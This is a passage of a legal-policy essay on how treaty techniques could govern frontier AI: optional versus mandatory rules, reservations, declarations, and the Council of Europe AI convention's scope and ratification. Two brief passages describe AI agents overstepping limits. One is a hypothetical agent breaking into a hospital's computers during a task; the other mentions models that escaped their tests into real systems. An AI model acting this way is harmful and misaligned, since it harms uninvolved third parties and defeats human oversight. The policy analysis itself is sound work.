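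Some scholars doubted that differences in contract law were what kept small firms from selling abroad, since language, delivery and the prospect of a foreign lawsuit also deterred them. According to a textbook that Loizou quotes, much of the criticism concerned the regime's scope and optional structure, and few critics seriously disputed the quality of its rules.

Consumer protection made the optional structure contentious. Under the EU's general rules, a trader that picks a foreign law cannot deprive customers of the protection their home law guarantees. This safeguard would not have applied to the common rules, because they would have been part of the home law. Both sides had to agree to use them, but in practice the trader would have decided which rules to offer, with little reason to offer any that cost it more than the ordinary ones. Countries with strong consumer laws could therefore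 expect traders to use the new regime wherever it was weaker. The CISG had avoided this conflict by excluding most consumer sales.

The Commission brought back many of the rules in 2015, and they became two directives in 2019, one on goods and one on digital content and services. Neither is optional, since member states had to write them into national law and a trader cannot contract out of them to a consumer's disadvantage.

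### Rules that the parties cannot exclude

Shipping has used mandatory uniform law for a century. Shipowners in the nineteenth century printed clauses on their bills of lading (receipts for cargo that also entitle the holder to collect it) that freed them from liability even for their own negligence. Merchants who shipped goods had little power to object, and the bill often passed to a buyer on another continent who had no part in negotiating its terms.

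On the voyages they cover, the 1924 Hague Rules void any clause that relieves the carrier of liability for negligence or reduces that liability below the level in the rules. The carrier may accept more liability. In return, shipowners got a limit of £100 per package and a list of defences, including the crew's errors in navigation. The 1999 Montreal Convention on air travel has a similar provision, which voids the clause but leaves the rest of the contract in force.

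Governments are less willing to accept mandatory rules that raise costs for a national industry. The Hamburg Rules of 1978 increased shipowners' liability and dropped the navigation defence. They entered into force in 1992, but according to UNCITRAL's table, Greece, China and Japan, which have three of the largest merchant fleets, are not parties. The table also lists the Rotterdam Rules of 2008, which were meant to replace the older carriage treaties, as not yet in force.

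### A developer, a cloud provider and a customer

The CISG itself would be a poor fit for AI services, because it covers goods, and access to a model on a remote server is closer to a service. So suppose that the United States, Singapore and Germany, all members of the CISG, ratify a new convention on the supply of AI models with the same structure. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a supplier must:

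- test the model for dangerous capabilities before delivery and hand over the results;
- report serious incidents to the other party within 72 hours;
- be able to suspend the model;
- pay for the other party's losses if it breaks these rules.

An American developer licenses a model to a cloud provider in Singapore, which runs it and sells access to a freight company in Germany. The freight company uses it to operate software agents that book cargo space. While looking for a delivery record, one agent breaks into the computers of the hospital in country D. The hospital has never dealt with any of the three companies.

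By default the convention applies to both contracts, even if the companies never mentioned it, because each contract is between businesses in two different member states. If the developer skipped the tests, the freight company can claim its losses from the provider, and the provider can claim from the developer. If the United States did not join, the contract between the provider and the freight company would still fall under the convention, but the licence generally would not. The provider could then owe its customer for the missing tests without being able to recover the money from the developer.

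The companies can also exclude the convention, and the CISG surveys suggest that many would. The developer's lawyers would put an exclusion clause into its standard terms, the provider would copy it into its own, and the freight company would have to decide whether to object. A large customer might insist on the tests, but a small one would probably accept the terms. The EU's AI Act would still apply as far as it covers the model and the companies, because a contract cannot exclude public law, but the duties that came only from the convention would not.

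The companies might rationally agree to this. In an invented example, testing costs €400,000 and cuts the chance of one serious break-in, across all contracts for the model, from 2% to 0.5%. A break-in would cost the developer and its contract partners €5 million and outsiders €60 million.

| | Expected loss that testing avoids |
|---|---|
| Companies in the contracts | 1.5% of €5 million = €75,000 |
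| Outsiders such as the hospital | 1.5% of €60 million = €900,000 |

The companies together save €325,000 by dropping the tests, and they can share the saving through a lower price. Outsiders lose €900,000, so the net loss is €575,000. If outsiders could expect to recover more than about 36% of their losses by suing the companies, keeping the tests would cost the companies less than dropping them. But a hospital that has to prove fault with evidence on another continent may well recover less than that.

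The freight company can lose too. If it is too small to bargain, it may get the untested model without the lower price.

### Where optional rules suit AI

These figures support the usual argument that optional rules suit the terms between the parties but do not protect outsiders. The CISG's limits also support it, since the convention leaves the injured visitor's claim to national law. Gillette and Scott consider a default good if most contracting parties would choose it, which is a reasonable test for late deliveries. They note that buyers in one sale are likely to be sellers in the next, so neither side gains much from a slanted rule. But a hospital never sells frontier models, and a default that suited every developer and customer could still be dangerous for it.

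Optional rules can also fail a party to the contract when the other side writes it. The Italian camera buyer would have been a party, and so was the merchant who had to accept the shipowner's terms, but optional rules served neither well. Individuals and small firms that buy AI services are in a similar position.

Optional rules can also benefit outsiders. The freight company does not want its agents breaking into hospitals, and its insurer might require it to keep the testing rule. An optional text can become a benchmark too. Schroeter shows that drafters of later treaties voluntarily used the CISG as a model. A judge in a negligence case could draw on an optional AI convention much as on the White House Accord. These effects are unreliable, especially if companies exclude safety rules as automatically as American firms exclude the CISG.

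The obvious solution is to keep most rules optional and make a few mandatory, following the model of the Hague Rules, so that a contract can raise the minimum but not lower it.

| Rule | Who mainly loses if the parties drop it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates and service levels | The customer | Optional |
| The customer's right to audit the developer | The customer | Optional |
| Compensation between the parties | The customer | Optional, except for consumers and small firms |
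| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Outsiders | Minimum |
| Reports of serious incidents | Outsiders | Minimum, with a copy to a public authority |
| Ability to suspend the model | Both | Minimum |

This would stop the companies in the example from bargaining the tests away. But if the drafters also copied Article 1, the provider could still avoid the tests by opening a subsidiary in Germany and selling to the freight company from there. Both businesses would then be in the same country, and the convention covers only international contracts. Carriage conventions avoid this problem because, as Schroeter points out, whether they apply depends on the ports where a ship loads and unloads, not on where the parties have their offices. Whether an AI convention applies could depend on the countries where people can use the model. Even then, the minimum would not cover a developer that ran a model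 only inside its own company, because there would be no contract.

Enforcement is a bigger weakness. A judge strikes out a shipowner's clause only after a cargo owner has lost money and sued. If the developer, the provider and the freight company are all content to skip the tests, none of them will sue. The minimum would do little unless the hospital had its own claim or a regulator could act without a lawsuit, and either would require duties in public law or tort law that go well beyond a sales convention.

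A mandatory minimum would also make ratification harder, as it did for the Hamburg Rules, and the United States would face the most pressure from its own developers to stay out. The drafters of the Hague Rules won shipowners' support by limiting damages, and developers would probably ask for a limit too. With a cap, the hospital would not recover all its losses after a large attack, but if the cap came with compulsory insurance and liability without proof of fault, the hospital would have a better chance of being paid than it has now.

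## Reservations and declarations: letting states join on different terms

The Hamburg Rules allow no reservations, so Greece, China and Japan could join only by accepting higher liability for their shipowners, and they stayed out. Other treaties let a state join while excluding a clause it dislikes. According to a report to the International Law Commission, governments most want this freedom when a treaty deals with sensitive matters or imposes unusually heavy duties, and when it binds states in very different situations. A treaty on frontier AI would probably meet these conditions, since it would touch military secrets and bind a few countries with leading developers alongside many that have none.

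### The Genocide Convention and the end of unanimity

Under the traditional rule, a reservation had no effect unless every other party accepted it, so a single refusal was enough to keep the reserving state out of the treaty. The rule came from contract law, where a party that wants different terms has to get the others to agree to them.

The Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly approved in December 1948, had no article on reservations. The Soviet Union and several of its allies wanted to join without accepting the clause that lets one party take another to the International Court of Justice. Other governments objected, and the UN Secretary-General, who received the ratifications, had no agreed rule for deciding who was a party. In November 1950 the Assembly asked the court for advice.

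In *Reservations to the Convention on Genocide* (1951), the International Court of Justice held by seven votes to five that a state can be a party to the Genocide Convention despite objections to its reservation, if the reservation is compatible with the convention's object and purpose. The judges accepted that requiring unanimous consent to reservations was sound in principle but thought that a convention meant for the whole world needed more flexibility. They also pointed out that majority votes had settled much of its text, so some states were bound to dislike parts of it.

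The *Advisory Opinion on Reservations to the Convention on Genocide*, reprinted in full by Justia, rejects the view that any objection can exclude a state, because a dispute over a minor clause would then shrink a convention meant to be universal. It also rejects the view that sovereignty allows any reservation, because a state could then join and disregard the convention's purpose. The judges left each party to apply the test for itself and conceded that parties would reach different answers. They noted that an article on reservations would have avoided the problem.

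The test can permit significant reservations. In 2006 the court considered a genocide claim by the Democratic Republic of the Congo against Rwanda, which had reserved against the same clause on the court's jurisdiction. The judges held that the reservation was compatible with the convention because it left the duty not to commit genocide intact and removed only one way of enforcing it. The court therefore could not hear the claim. By the same reasoning, a state might join an AI treaty, accept every safety duty and validly exclude the clause that lets anyone take it to court.

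### Accepting, objecting and staying silent

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties adopted the object-and-purpose test as a general rule. Under Articles 19 to 23 (FCDO, 1980), a state can make a reservation only when it signs or joins a treaty, and it must confirm a reservation made at signature when it ratifies. It cannot make a reservation that the treaty prohibits or, if the treaty lists the permitted reservations, one that is not on the list. Otherwise, the reservation must be compatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

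Suppose a treaty requires every party to tell the others about a serious AI incident within 72 hours, and one state joins with a reservation that gives it 30 days. The reservation's effect depends on how each of the other parties responds to it.

| Another party's reaction | Result between that party and the reserving state |
|---|---|
| It accepts, or does not object in time | Both have 30 days |
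| It objects | The treaty applies, but the 72-hour deadline does not apply to the extent of the reservation |
| It objects and opposes the treaty's entry into force between them | They have no treaty relations |

The other parties must still report to one another within 72 hours. A party is normally treated as accepting the reservation if it has not objected within twelve months of being told of it or by the date on which it consented to the treaty, whichever is later.

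The first row shows the reciprocal effect of a reservation. The reserving state gives itself more time, and the party that accepts gets the same extra time towards it. The second row is odd because the objector doesn't get the 72-hour deadline it wanted, and lawyers can argue about which deadline, if any, replaces it. An objection without the further step in the third row is often little more than a protest.

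Some treaties fall outside this scheme. If a small group of states negotiated the treaty and each joined on the condition that it would apply in full to all of them, a reservation needs everyone's acceptance. A pact among the handful of states with frontier developers might well be such a treaty. A reservation to the founding treaty of an international organisation needs the consent of the organisation's competent body, unless the treaty provides otherwise. This rule would apply to the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization.

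The International Law Commission spent 18 years working on what the Vienna Convention had left unclear about reservations. Its guidelines appear in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). A state cannot withdraw its acceptance of a reservation, but the reserving state can withdraw the reservation at any time without anyone's consent. The guide also recommends that states periodically review their reservations and consider withdrawing those that have served their purpose.

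It is hard to say exactly which reservations fail the object-and-purpose test. In a decision in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights remarked that incompatibility is "easier claimed than substantiated". The African Commission relied on the International Law Commission's definition, under which a reservation fails if it affects an essential element of the treaty in a way that impairs the treaty's reason for existing. Damage to one or two rights is not necessarily enough.

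An impermissible reservation is void, and according to a 2010 commentary by the International Law Commission, another state cannot make it valid by accepting it. Lawyers disagree about whether the state that made the reservation is still bound by the treaty. The 1951 opinion implies that the state is not a party at all, while the 2011 guide presumes that it is bound without its reservation unless it intended otherwise. Usually no court settles the question. When Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it reserved the right not to observe any term that conflicts with Islamic law. About a dozen European governments objected, most of them arguing that the reservation was too broad or too vague, but they kept the convention in force with Saudi Arabia.

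### A closed list: the sales convention

The UN sales convention, the CISG, avoids these disputes because Article 98 prohibits all reservations except the five that Articles 92 to 96 expressly authorise. In *Uniformity and Standardized Flexibility under the CISG* (2025), Schroeter calls this "standardized flexibility", meaning that the drafters decided in advance which provisions a state may exclude and what happens when it does. They did so because the commercial judges and arbitrators who apply the convention cannot be expected to know much treaty law.

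In the table, the origins of the five CISG reservations come from Schroeter's *Reservations and the CISG* (2015), and the states that currently use them come from lists kept by UNCITRAL and the Pace Institute of International Commercial Law.

| Article | What a state may exclude | Who asked for it | States using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | The part on forming contracts, or the part on the parties' rights and duties | Scandinavian countries | Saudi Arabia |
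| 93 | Some of its territories | UNCITRAL's secretariat, with support from Australia and Canada | Australia, Denmark, New Zealand |
| 94 | Sales between countries with similar sales laws | Scandinavian countries | Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Sweden |
| 95 | The second route into the convention, through private international law | Czechoslovakia | Armenia, China, Laos, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Singapore, Slovakia, United States |
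| 96 | Contracts not made in writing | Soviet Union | Argentina, Armenia, Belarus, Chile, North Korea, Paraguay, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam |

Of the 97 parties, 23 have at least one of these exclusions in effect. Canada used Article 93 to bring in its provinces one group at a time, and its declarations now cover the whole country.

Several states have withdrawn their exclusions. Canada withdrew an Article 95 declaration for British Columbia in 1992. Between 2011 and 2014, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden withdrew their exclusions of the part on forming contracts after more than 20 years. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, China and Hungary dropped their requirement for written contracts. The CISG Advisory Council's *Use of Reservations under the CISG*, a statement by a private group of scholars, urges the remaining states to follow. Schroeter compares such a reservation to a test drive, in which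 a hesitant government sees how the convention works in its courts before accepting the parts that worry it. But the Scandinavian countries extended their Article 94 declarations when they withdrew the others, so some exclusions are meant to last.

The closed list requires governments to foresee which reservations they will need, because nobody can add an item later. At the 1980 conference, the Egyptian and Iraqi delegates suggested a reservation on the duty to pay interest, which many Muslim jurists consider unlawful, but nobody formally proposed it. When Saudi Arabia joined in 2023, it could not exclude only the two articles on interest, so it excluded the whole 64-article part that contains them. Schroeter describes this as the most far-reaching reservation in the convention's history. Even this exclusion is incomplete, because if a Swiss company sells to a Saudi buyer and the case comes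 before a Swiss court, the court will generally apply Swiss law, which includes the excluded part.

The other weakness is that judges miss reservations, especially those of foreign states. Schroeter cites a Frankfurt court that overlooked Sweden's reservation in 1994 and a Naumburg court that overlooked Denmark's in 1999. Drafting also affects how judges handle reservations. Article 92 specifies exactly how a judge should treat a state that uses it. Article 95, which the conference adopted on its second-to-last day by 24 votes to 7 with 16 abstentions, contains no such instruction, and scholars still argue about its effect.

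### Rewards for the strictest choice: the Cape Town Convention

The 2001 Cape Town Convention and its aircraft protocol are meant to help lenders recover a jet when an airline stops repaying the loan that bought it. Courts in some countries may take years to release the jet, so lenders charge airlines there more to borrow. The convention lets lenders record their claims in an international register and gives them remedies, including repossessing the jet and having it removed from the national register and flown out. More than 80 states have joined the aircraft protocol.

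The Cape Town Convention prohibits reservations but authorises many declarations. The International Law Commission's *Reservations to Treaties*, a draft commentary from 2000, treats a statement that excludes a provision under an opt-out clause as a reservation, whatever the statement is called. Some Cape Town declarations instead add a duty that would not otherwise apply. Each state must declare whether a lender needs a court's permission to use remedies for which the convention itself does not require going to court.

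The most important choice for lenders is how to handle insolvency. Under Alternative A, an airline's administrator must either fix the defaults or hand over the jet by the end of a waiting period that the state sets. Alternative B gives the local court more discretion. A state that chooses neither keeps its ordinary insolvency law.

Governments that guarantee loans for aircraft exports reward states for choosing Alternative A. The 2011 Aircraft Sector Understanding, negotiated at the OECD, sets minimum charges for these guarantees. It allows an airline up to 10% off the minimum charge if its state has made a specified set of declarations and put them into national law. The set includes Alternative A with a waiting period of at most 60 days. If the minimum charge on a $40 million loan for one jet were 8%, or $3.2 million, the full discount would save the airline $320,000. Airlines therefore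 have a reason to lobby their own governments for the strictest option.

Two cases have tested these promises. India joined in 2008 and chose Alternative A with a two-month waiting period, but Parliament did not pass a statute to give it full effect. When the airline Go First entered insolvency in May 2023, a tribunal froze all claims under ordinary Indian law, and the companies that had leased it 54 aircraft could not take them back. In April 2024, almost a year later, the Delhi High Court ordered the regulator to deregister the aircraft. Parliament passed the missing statute in 2025.

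Russia's breach was deliberate. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts with Russian airlines. The companies terminated the leases and asked for their aircraft back. In mid-March Russia passed a law that let its airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them. Owners lost control of more than 400 aircraft, worth roughly $10 billion, and the deregistration requests that Russia had agreed to honour had little effect.

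The convention gives a leasing company no tribunal in which to sue the state itself, so the owners turned to their insurers. In June 2025 the High Court in London held that war-risk policies covered the losses before it. Cheaper credit had also stopped working as a reward, because sanctions had already cut Russian airlines off from Western finance. An AI treaty that rewarded strict declarations with, say, easier access to advanced chips would face the same limit. The reward might persuade a state to accept foreign testers in normal times, but it would not influence a state that had already lost access to the chips.

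### Notifying differences: Article 38 of the Chicago Convention

The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, which has 193 parties, uses a looser method. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose council adopts technical standards on subjects such as pilot licences and runway markings. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO immediately, and the council must inform the other states. After a standard is amended, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days to notify ICAO.

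Unlike a reservation, this lets a state depart from a standard at any time, even decades after joining, without anyone's acceptance. The state must disclose the difference, which can restrict its aircraft and pilots abroad. Other countries are obliged to recognise an aircraft's certificate only if the rules behind it are at least as strict as the international minimum. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of a standard, the certificate or licence must record the shortfall, and the holder then needs permission from each foreign state it wants to enter.

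Over the high seas, however, Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of the air compulsory, and states cannot file differences. Two aircraft on a collision course over the Atlantic have to turn the same way, so a state that followed its own rule would endanger other states' aircraft as well as its own. Reporting is the system's weak point. ICAO has repeatedly found that states fail to notify differences or leave outdated notices in place, so a blank entry may mean that a state complies fully or that it did not report.

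Much of AI testing could work this way. Test methods change quickly, and a government that prefers its own cyberattack test to the international one could publish the difference and let importing countries decide whether to trust the result. A rule on whether to test at all is more like the rule over the Atlantic, which allows no national differences.

### Treaties that allow no exceptions

Several treaties on shared dangers prohibit all reservations. They include the 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, the 1998 Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court and the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits reservations to its main articles and allows them to its technical annexes only if they are compatible with its object and purpose.

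Drafters prohibit reservations when the parties have traded concessions. A country gives up a chemical or a weapon because its rivals give it up too, and it would regret the bargain if a rival could exempt its most profitable factory. The 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare did not prohibit reservations, and many states joined on the condition that it would stop binding them towards an enemy that used such weapons first. For those states, the ban on use became a promise not to use the weapons first.

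Even when a treaty prohibits reservations, a state can make an exception by other means. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Its 1998 implementing statute lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no party such a right. Other parties could call that a breach, but the statute remains in force.

Some drafters prefer a temporary exception. Under Article 124 of the Rome Statute, a new party could refuse the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction for seven years over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. Only France and Colombia used this exception, and France gave it up early.

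### A state that exempts its military models

Suppose ten states negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. Each party must test every frontier model before its release or first use, and send the results to the other parties. The treaty does not mention reservations. Country A, home to a leading developer, joins with a reservation that excludes models "developed or used by its armed forces". Country B does not react, Country C objects, and Country D objects and refuses to have treaty relations with A.

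A would argue that the reservation is valid because the treaty's purpose is to make models on the market safe, and because AI laws commonly leave out defence, as the EU's AI Act does and the Council of Europe's convention largely does. D would answer that the purpose is to prevent disasters caused by untested models, and that a stolen military model is no safer than a stolen commercial one. The word "used" strengthens D's case. If A's army buys a licence for a commercial chatbot, the reservation seems to exempt the chatbot too, so any developer could escape the tests by finding a military customer. A narrower reservation, covering only models that the armed forces develop and operate, would have a better chance of being valid. But with no agreed judge, each state would act on its own view of whether a reservation is valid.

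If the reservation stands, the Vienna Convention releases the other states from the same duty towards State A. The table shows how much that release benefits them.

| Country | Must it test its own military models? | Must it send A those results? | What A owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, which accepted | Yes, because it owes this to the other eight parties | No | Tests and results for civilian models |
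| C, which objected | Yes, for the same reason | No | The same as B |
| D, which refused treaty relations | Yes, because it owes this to the eight parties other than A | No, and it owes A nothing else either | Nothing |

A's reservation formally affects only nine of the 45 pairs among ten parties. In practice, though, A is protected by everyone else's military tests and offers none in return. B cannot test a military model for eight countries and leave it untested for the ninth, and if it skips the test, it breaks its promise to the other eight. B can only withhold the results from A.

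The International Court of Justice wrote in 1951 that states have no individual interests to trade in the Genocide Convention, only a common one, so no one can speak of a balance of advantages between them. Schroeter similarly argues that uniform private law treaties set rules for a whole community and are not sets of bilateral bargains. The Geneva Protocol is different, because an army can refrain from using gas against one enemy while using it against another. Reciprocity can discourage reservations when a state can perform or withhold its duty country by country, as with visas, tariffs or the exchange of test results. A state cannot do this with the safety of a model that anyone might steal.

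D has gained little by objecting most strongly. A still has to test its civilian models because it owes this to the other parties, and the hospital benefits from those tests. But D no longer has a right to see the results or to complain if A cheats. B may come to regret its silence, because it cannot withdraw its acceptance and can now add a matching reservation only if no other party objects. Bolivia got around a similar problem by leaving the UN's 1961 drug convention, with effect from 2012, and rejoining in 2013 with a reservation for chewing coca leaf. If enough of the nine did the same, all the military models would be outside the treaty.

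Better drafting could prevent most of this. The treaty could prohibit reservations to the duty to test and offer a closed list of declarations on how a state tests its military models. A state might, for example, declare that its own security-cleared staff will run the tests and that it will send the other parties a signed certificate but no results. The declaration would lapse unless the state renewed it every few years. A certificate is weaker than an outside test because nobody abroad can check it, but it gives the other parties a statement that they can later prove false. For requests the drafters did not foresee, the treaty could copy the drug convention, under which a reservation outside the permitted list stands unless a third of the parties object. Only 15 states objected to Bolivia's reservation, far fewer than the roughly 60 needed to block it.

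### Do reservations bring in more members?

Pellet, the French jurist who led the International Law Commission's work on reservations, argues that they help more states accept the core of a treaty. He disagrees with human rights activists who regard them as an absolute evil. Researchers cannot rerun a negotiation without the reservations, so most of the evidence on their effects comes from comparing treaties and from what governments said at the time.

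The sales convention offers some support for letting states join on different terms. According to Schroeter, the Scandinavian countries and the Soviet bloc made clear during the drafting that they could not ratify without the exclusions they wanted, and most of them joined once they got them. By April 2005 the 65 parties had made 31 reservations. The concession to the Soviet bloc also let the majority keep the rule that a contract need not be in writing, which several of the objectors have since accepted. If the drafters had left out the question of written form, as they did with the validity of contracts, national laws would still govern it everywhere.

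Later accessions suggest that this effect is limited. UNCITRAL's table lists 24 states that have joined since the start of 2009, and only four of them (Vietnam, North Korea, Laos and Saudi Arabia) excluded anything. Egypt and Iraq, which had wanted a reservation on interest, joined without one, as did 13 other states with an Islamic tradition on Schroeter's list. Another 31 states that observe Islamic law remain outside, and commentators often blame the interest rules. But Schroeter notes that states also commonly stay out because they have other legislative priorities or lack money or expertise, and a reservation would not solve those problems.

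Treaties that allow no reservations can also attract nearly every state. The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties and the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193. The Montreal Protocol built flexibility into the duties themselves, giving developing countries ten extra years to meet its first limits and a fund to help pay for the change. The Rome Statute, which also bars reservations, has about 125 parties, but not the United States, China or Russia. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of barring reservations, because the treaties differ in how much they require of powerful states.

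A reservation can remove nearly all of a treaty's effect. One of the 1964 sales treaties allowed a state to apply the treaty's rules only to contracts whose parties had expressly chosen them. The United Kingdom and the Gambia joined on that basis in the 1970s, and Schroeter found no reported case in which the treaty applied in either country. At the 1980 Vienna conference, Australia's delegate supported a similar clause, arguing that it would attract more ratifications. Others replied that a state using it would have almost no obligations, and the conference rejected the clause.

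For a frontier AI treaty, which states join would matter more than how many. If the United States and China would join only with their military models exempt, the other states would have to choose between that treaty and one that neither joins. Most of the models that a criminal in C could buy or download are commercial, so the treaty would still cover them under a narrow military exemption, but not under one as broad as A's.

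## The Council of Europe convention on AI: a flexible treaty in practice

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding AI treaty of general scope, already contains the military exemption that country A wanted, since it leaves out national defence altogether. It also lets each party decide how to deal with private companies, and it prohibits all reservations except one. More than two years after the convention opened for signature, it is possible to see which of these options governments have used.

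The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly called for a binding instrument in 2019. An expert group reported in December 2021 on what it might contain, and a second committee then negotiated the text. The EU, 68 observers from civil society and industry, and eleven non-member states took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature on 5 September. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reprints it with the drafters' explanatory report, which helps readers understand the text but is not an authoritative interpretation. Rotenberg served on both committees.

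### Two ways to cover a company

Article 3 sorts uses of AI by who is responsible for them. If a ministry uses AI to decide welfare claims, or hires a company to do so, the state must apply the whole convention. If a company acts on its own account, the state only has to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can do this in two ways:

- It can apply Chapters II to VI to companies. These cover principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy, remedies for victims, and risk management.
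- It can take "other appropriate measures", which the convention does not define.

Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The explanatory report says the duty is binding but does not necessarily require new legislation, and that "administrative and voluntary measures" can be enough. A government could therefore choose the second option, persuade its developers to sign a code of conduct and argue that it had complied.

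The drafters expected governments that chose the second option to do more as their regulation of companies evolved, but the convention sets no date for this. A party may also amend its declaration at any time, and nothing in Article 3 stops a state from switching from full application to "other appropriate measures".

The two options are also more similar than they appear, because the measures that Chapters II to VI require can include guidance, circulars and other steps with no legal force, according to the explanatory report. The first option does give a party a list of subjects to address, whereas the second lets the party write its own.

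### What falls outside

The convention excludes matters of national defence, in wording that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's own statute. For national security, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention but may choose to. This exemption covers national security activities whoever carries them out, including private contractors, but the activities must still respect international law. The convention still covers ordinary police work.

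The convention also covers systems that have both security and civilian uses, so far as their intended use is civilian. If an intelligence agency licenses a commercial chatbot, the agency's own use is exempt, but the version on sale to the public is not. This exemption is narrower than A's proposed reservation for any model "used by its armed forces". Each government still decides what counts as national security.

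The research exemption matters more for frontier developers. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a model, its earlier design and development should in principle comply too. A model used only inside the company is harder to classify, because the convention does not specify whether daily use by staff, for example to write code, makes it "available for use".

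The exception for testing could cover some of the incidents that prompted the Call for Control, in which models escaped their tests and got into real systems. A test that might disrupt a working hospital plausibly threatens its patients' rights. A government that accepted this would have to regulate the test, at least if it had chosen to apply the full convention to companies.

The only permitted reservation is for federal states. A federal government can limit its obligations to fit its constitution's division of powers, provided that the convention binds the central government. It must then send the relevant provisions to its states or provinces "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified on these terms, federal agencies would have to comply, but California would only be encouraged to apply the convention to its own police. The reservation would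 be a weak justification for not regulating frontier developers, because Congress can regulate companies that trade across state lines. No signatory had made this reservation by October 2026, but the United States, Canada and Switzerland can still do so when they ratify.

### Reports and a conference

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it has applied the convention to public authorities and companies. These reports would show what each government means by "other appropriate measures". The conference will decide their format, so it could ask for details such as the number of companies covered, or accept a general description.

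The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, discuss the effects of declarations and help parties settle disputes, but it cannot find a party in breach. Parties that disagree must negotiate or use another peaceful method of their choice, and neither can take the other to court unless both accept that court. The convention leaves day-to-day supervision to national bodies, which must be independent and have enough powers, expertise and money to do the work.

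The parties will also have to agree on votes. They must adopt the conference's rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, and the EU wants 27 votes, one per member state. If the convention starts with the minimum of five parties, the EU and four others with one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), if the EU does not get 27 votes, the European Commission should propose that member states be allowed to join alongside it. The decision also bars the Commission from discussing national security uses of AI at the conference, because national security is a matter for the member states.

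### Three declarations

By October 2026 three signatories had made the declaration on companies. The Dutch Treaty Database prints all three.

| Signatory | Date | Choice | How it will carry this out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | Applies Chapters II to VI to companies | Not specified |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | "Other appropriate measures" | Not specified |
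| European Union | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | Applies Chapters II to VI to companies | Through the AI Act, with other EU laws where relevant |

Norway's one-sentence declaration has the widest wording, covering the "activities of private actors" without qualification. The EU's declaration covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It might not cover a company that developed a model in the EU solely for customers abroad, whereas Norway's declaration would cover the same work done in Norway, subject to the research exemption.

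The EU has committed itself to more than Ukraine has, but its ratification gave companies no new duties. The Council of the EU decided to implement the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, which companies had to obey anyway. The convention could matter later if the EU weakened the AI Act so far that the Act no longer applied the principles in Chapters II to VI. Other parties could then complain, although the EU could respond by amending its declaration.

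Ukraine's declaration mostly repeats the words of Article 3, so other governments cannot tell what Ukraine plans to do about companies. The declaration also excludes Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains full control of it.

Switzerland has signed the convention but not made its declaration, and its plans show how voluntary measures might work. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft law will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government also plans guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments, and has already published a non-binding toolkit to help companies and trade associations write their own codes.

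### One ratification in two years

The convention had ten signatories on the day it opened for signature, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025. Albania, the most recent of the 21 signatories, signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe.

By October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 2026). The Council of the EU approved the convention on 21 April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova.

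The EU's decision also reduced the number of countries that can help bring the convention into force. Because the convention overlaps heavily with EU law, the Council concluded that only the EU should become a party. The 27 member states will therefore not ratify for themselves, at least for now. The three ratifications still needed from Council of Europe members must come from the 19 that are outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

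This also explains why some counts of signatories are much higher. Rotenberg gives 37 for January 2025 by counting the EU's signature as 27 states, but the EU counts only once toward entry into force.

Switzerland's timetable for ratifying the convention has slipped. In February 2025 the government decided to ratify, and it signed that March. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* set the end of 2026 as the deadline for opening public consultation on a bill, but by 28 October the consultation had moved to spring 2027. Parliament will consider the bill only after the consultation, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028.

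Some websites wrongly report that the convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. None of the three had ratified it, and France is not a separate signatory. If the four missing ratifications had arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports would have been due by April 2029.

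### Did the options hollow out the duty?

Critics object that the convention is weakest on private companies, where it matters most because they build nearly all frontier models. Civil-society groups argued during the negotiations that the same rules should apply to companies and public authorities. A state can join, choose "other appropriate measures" and impose no new legal duties on its developers, and other parties would find it hard to prove a breach.

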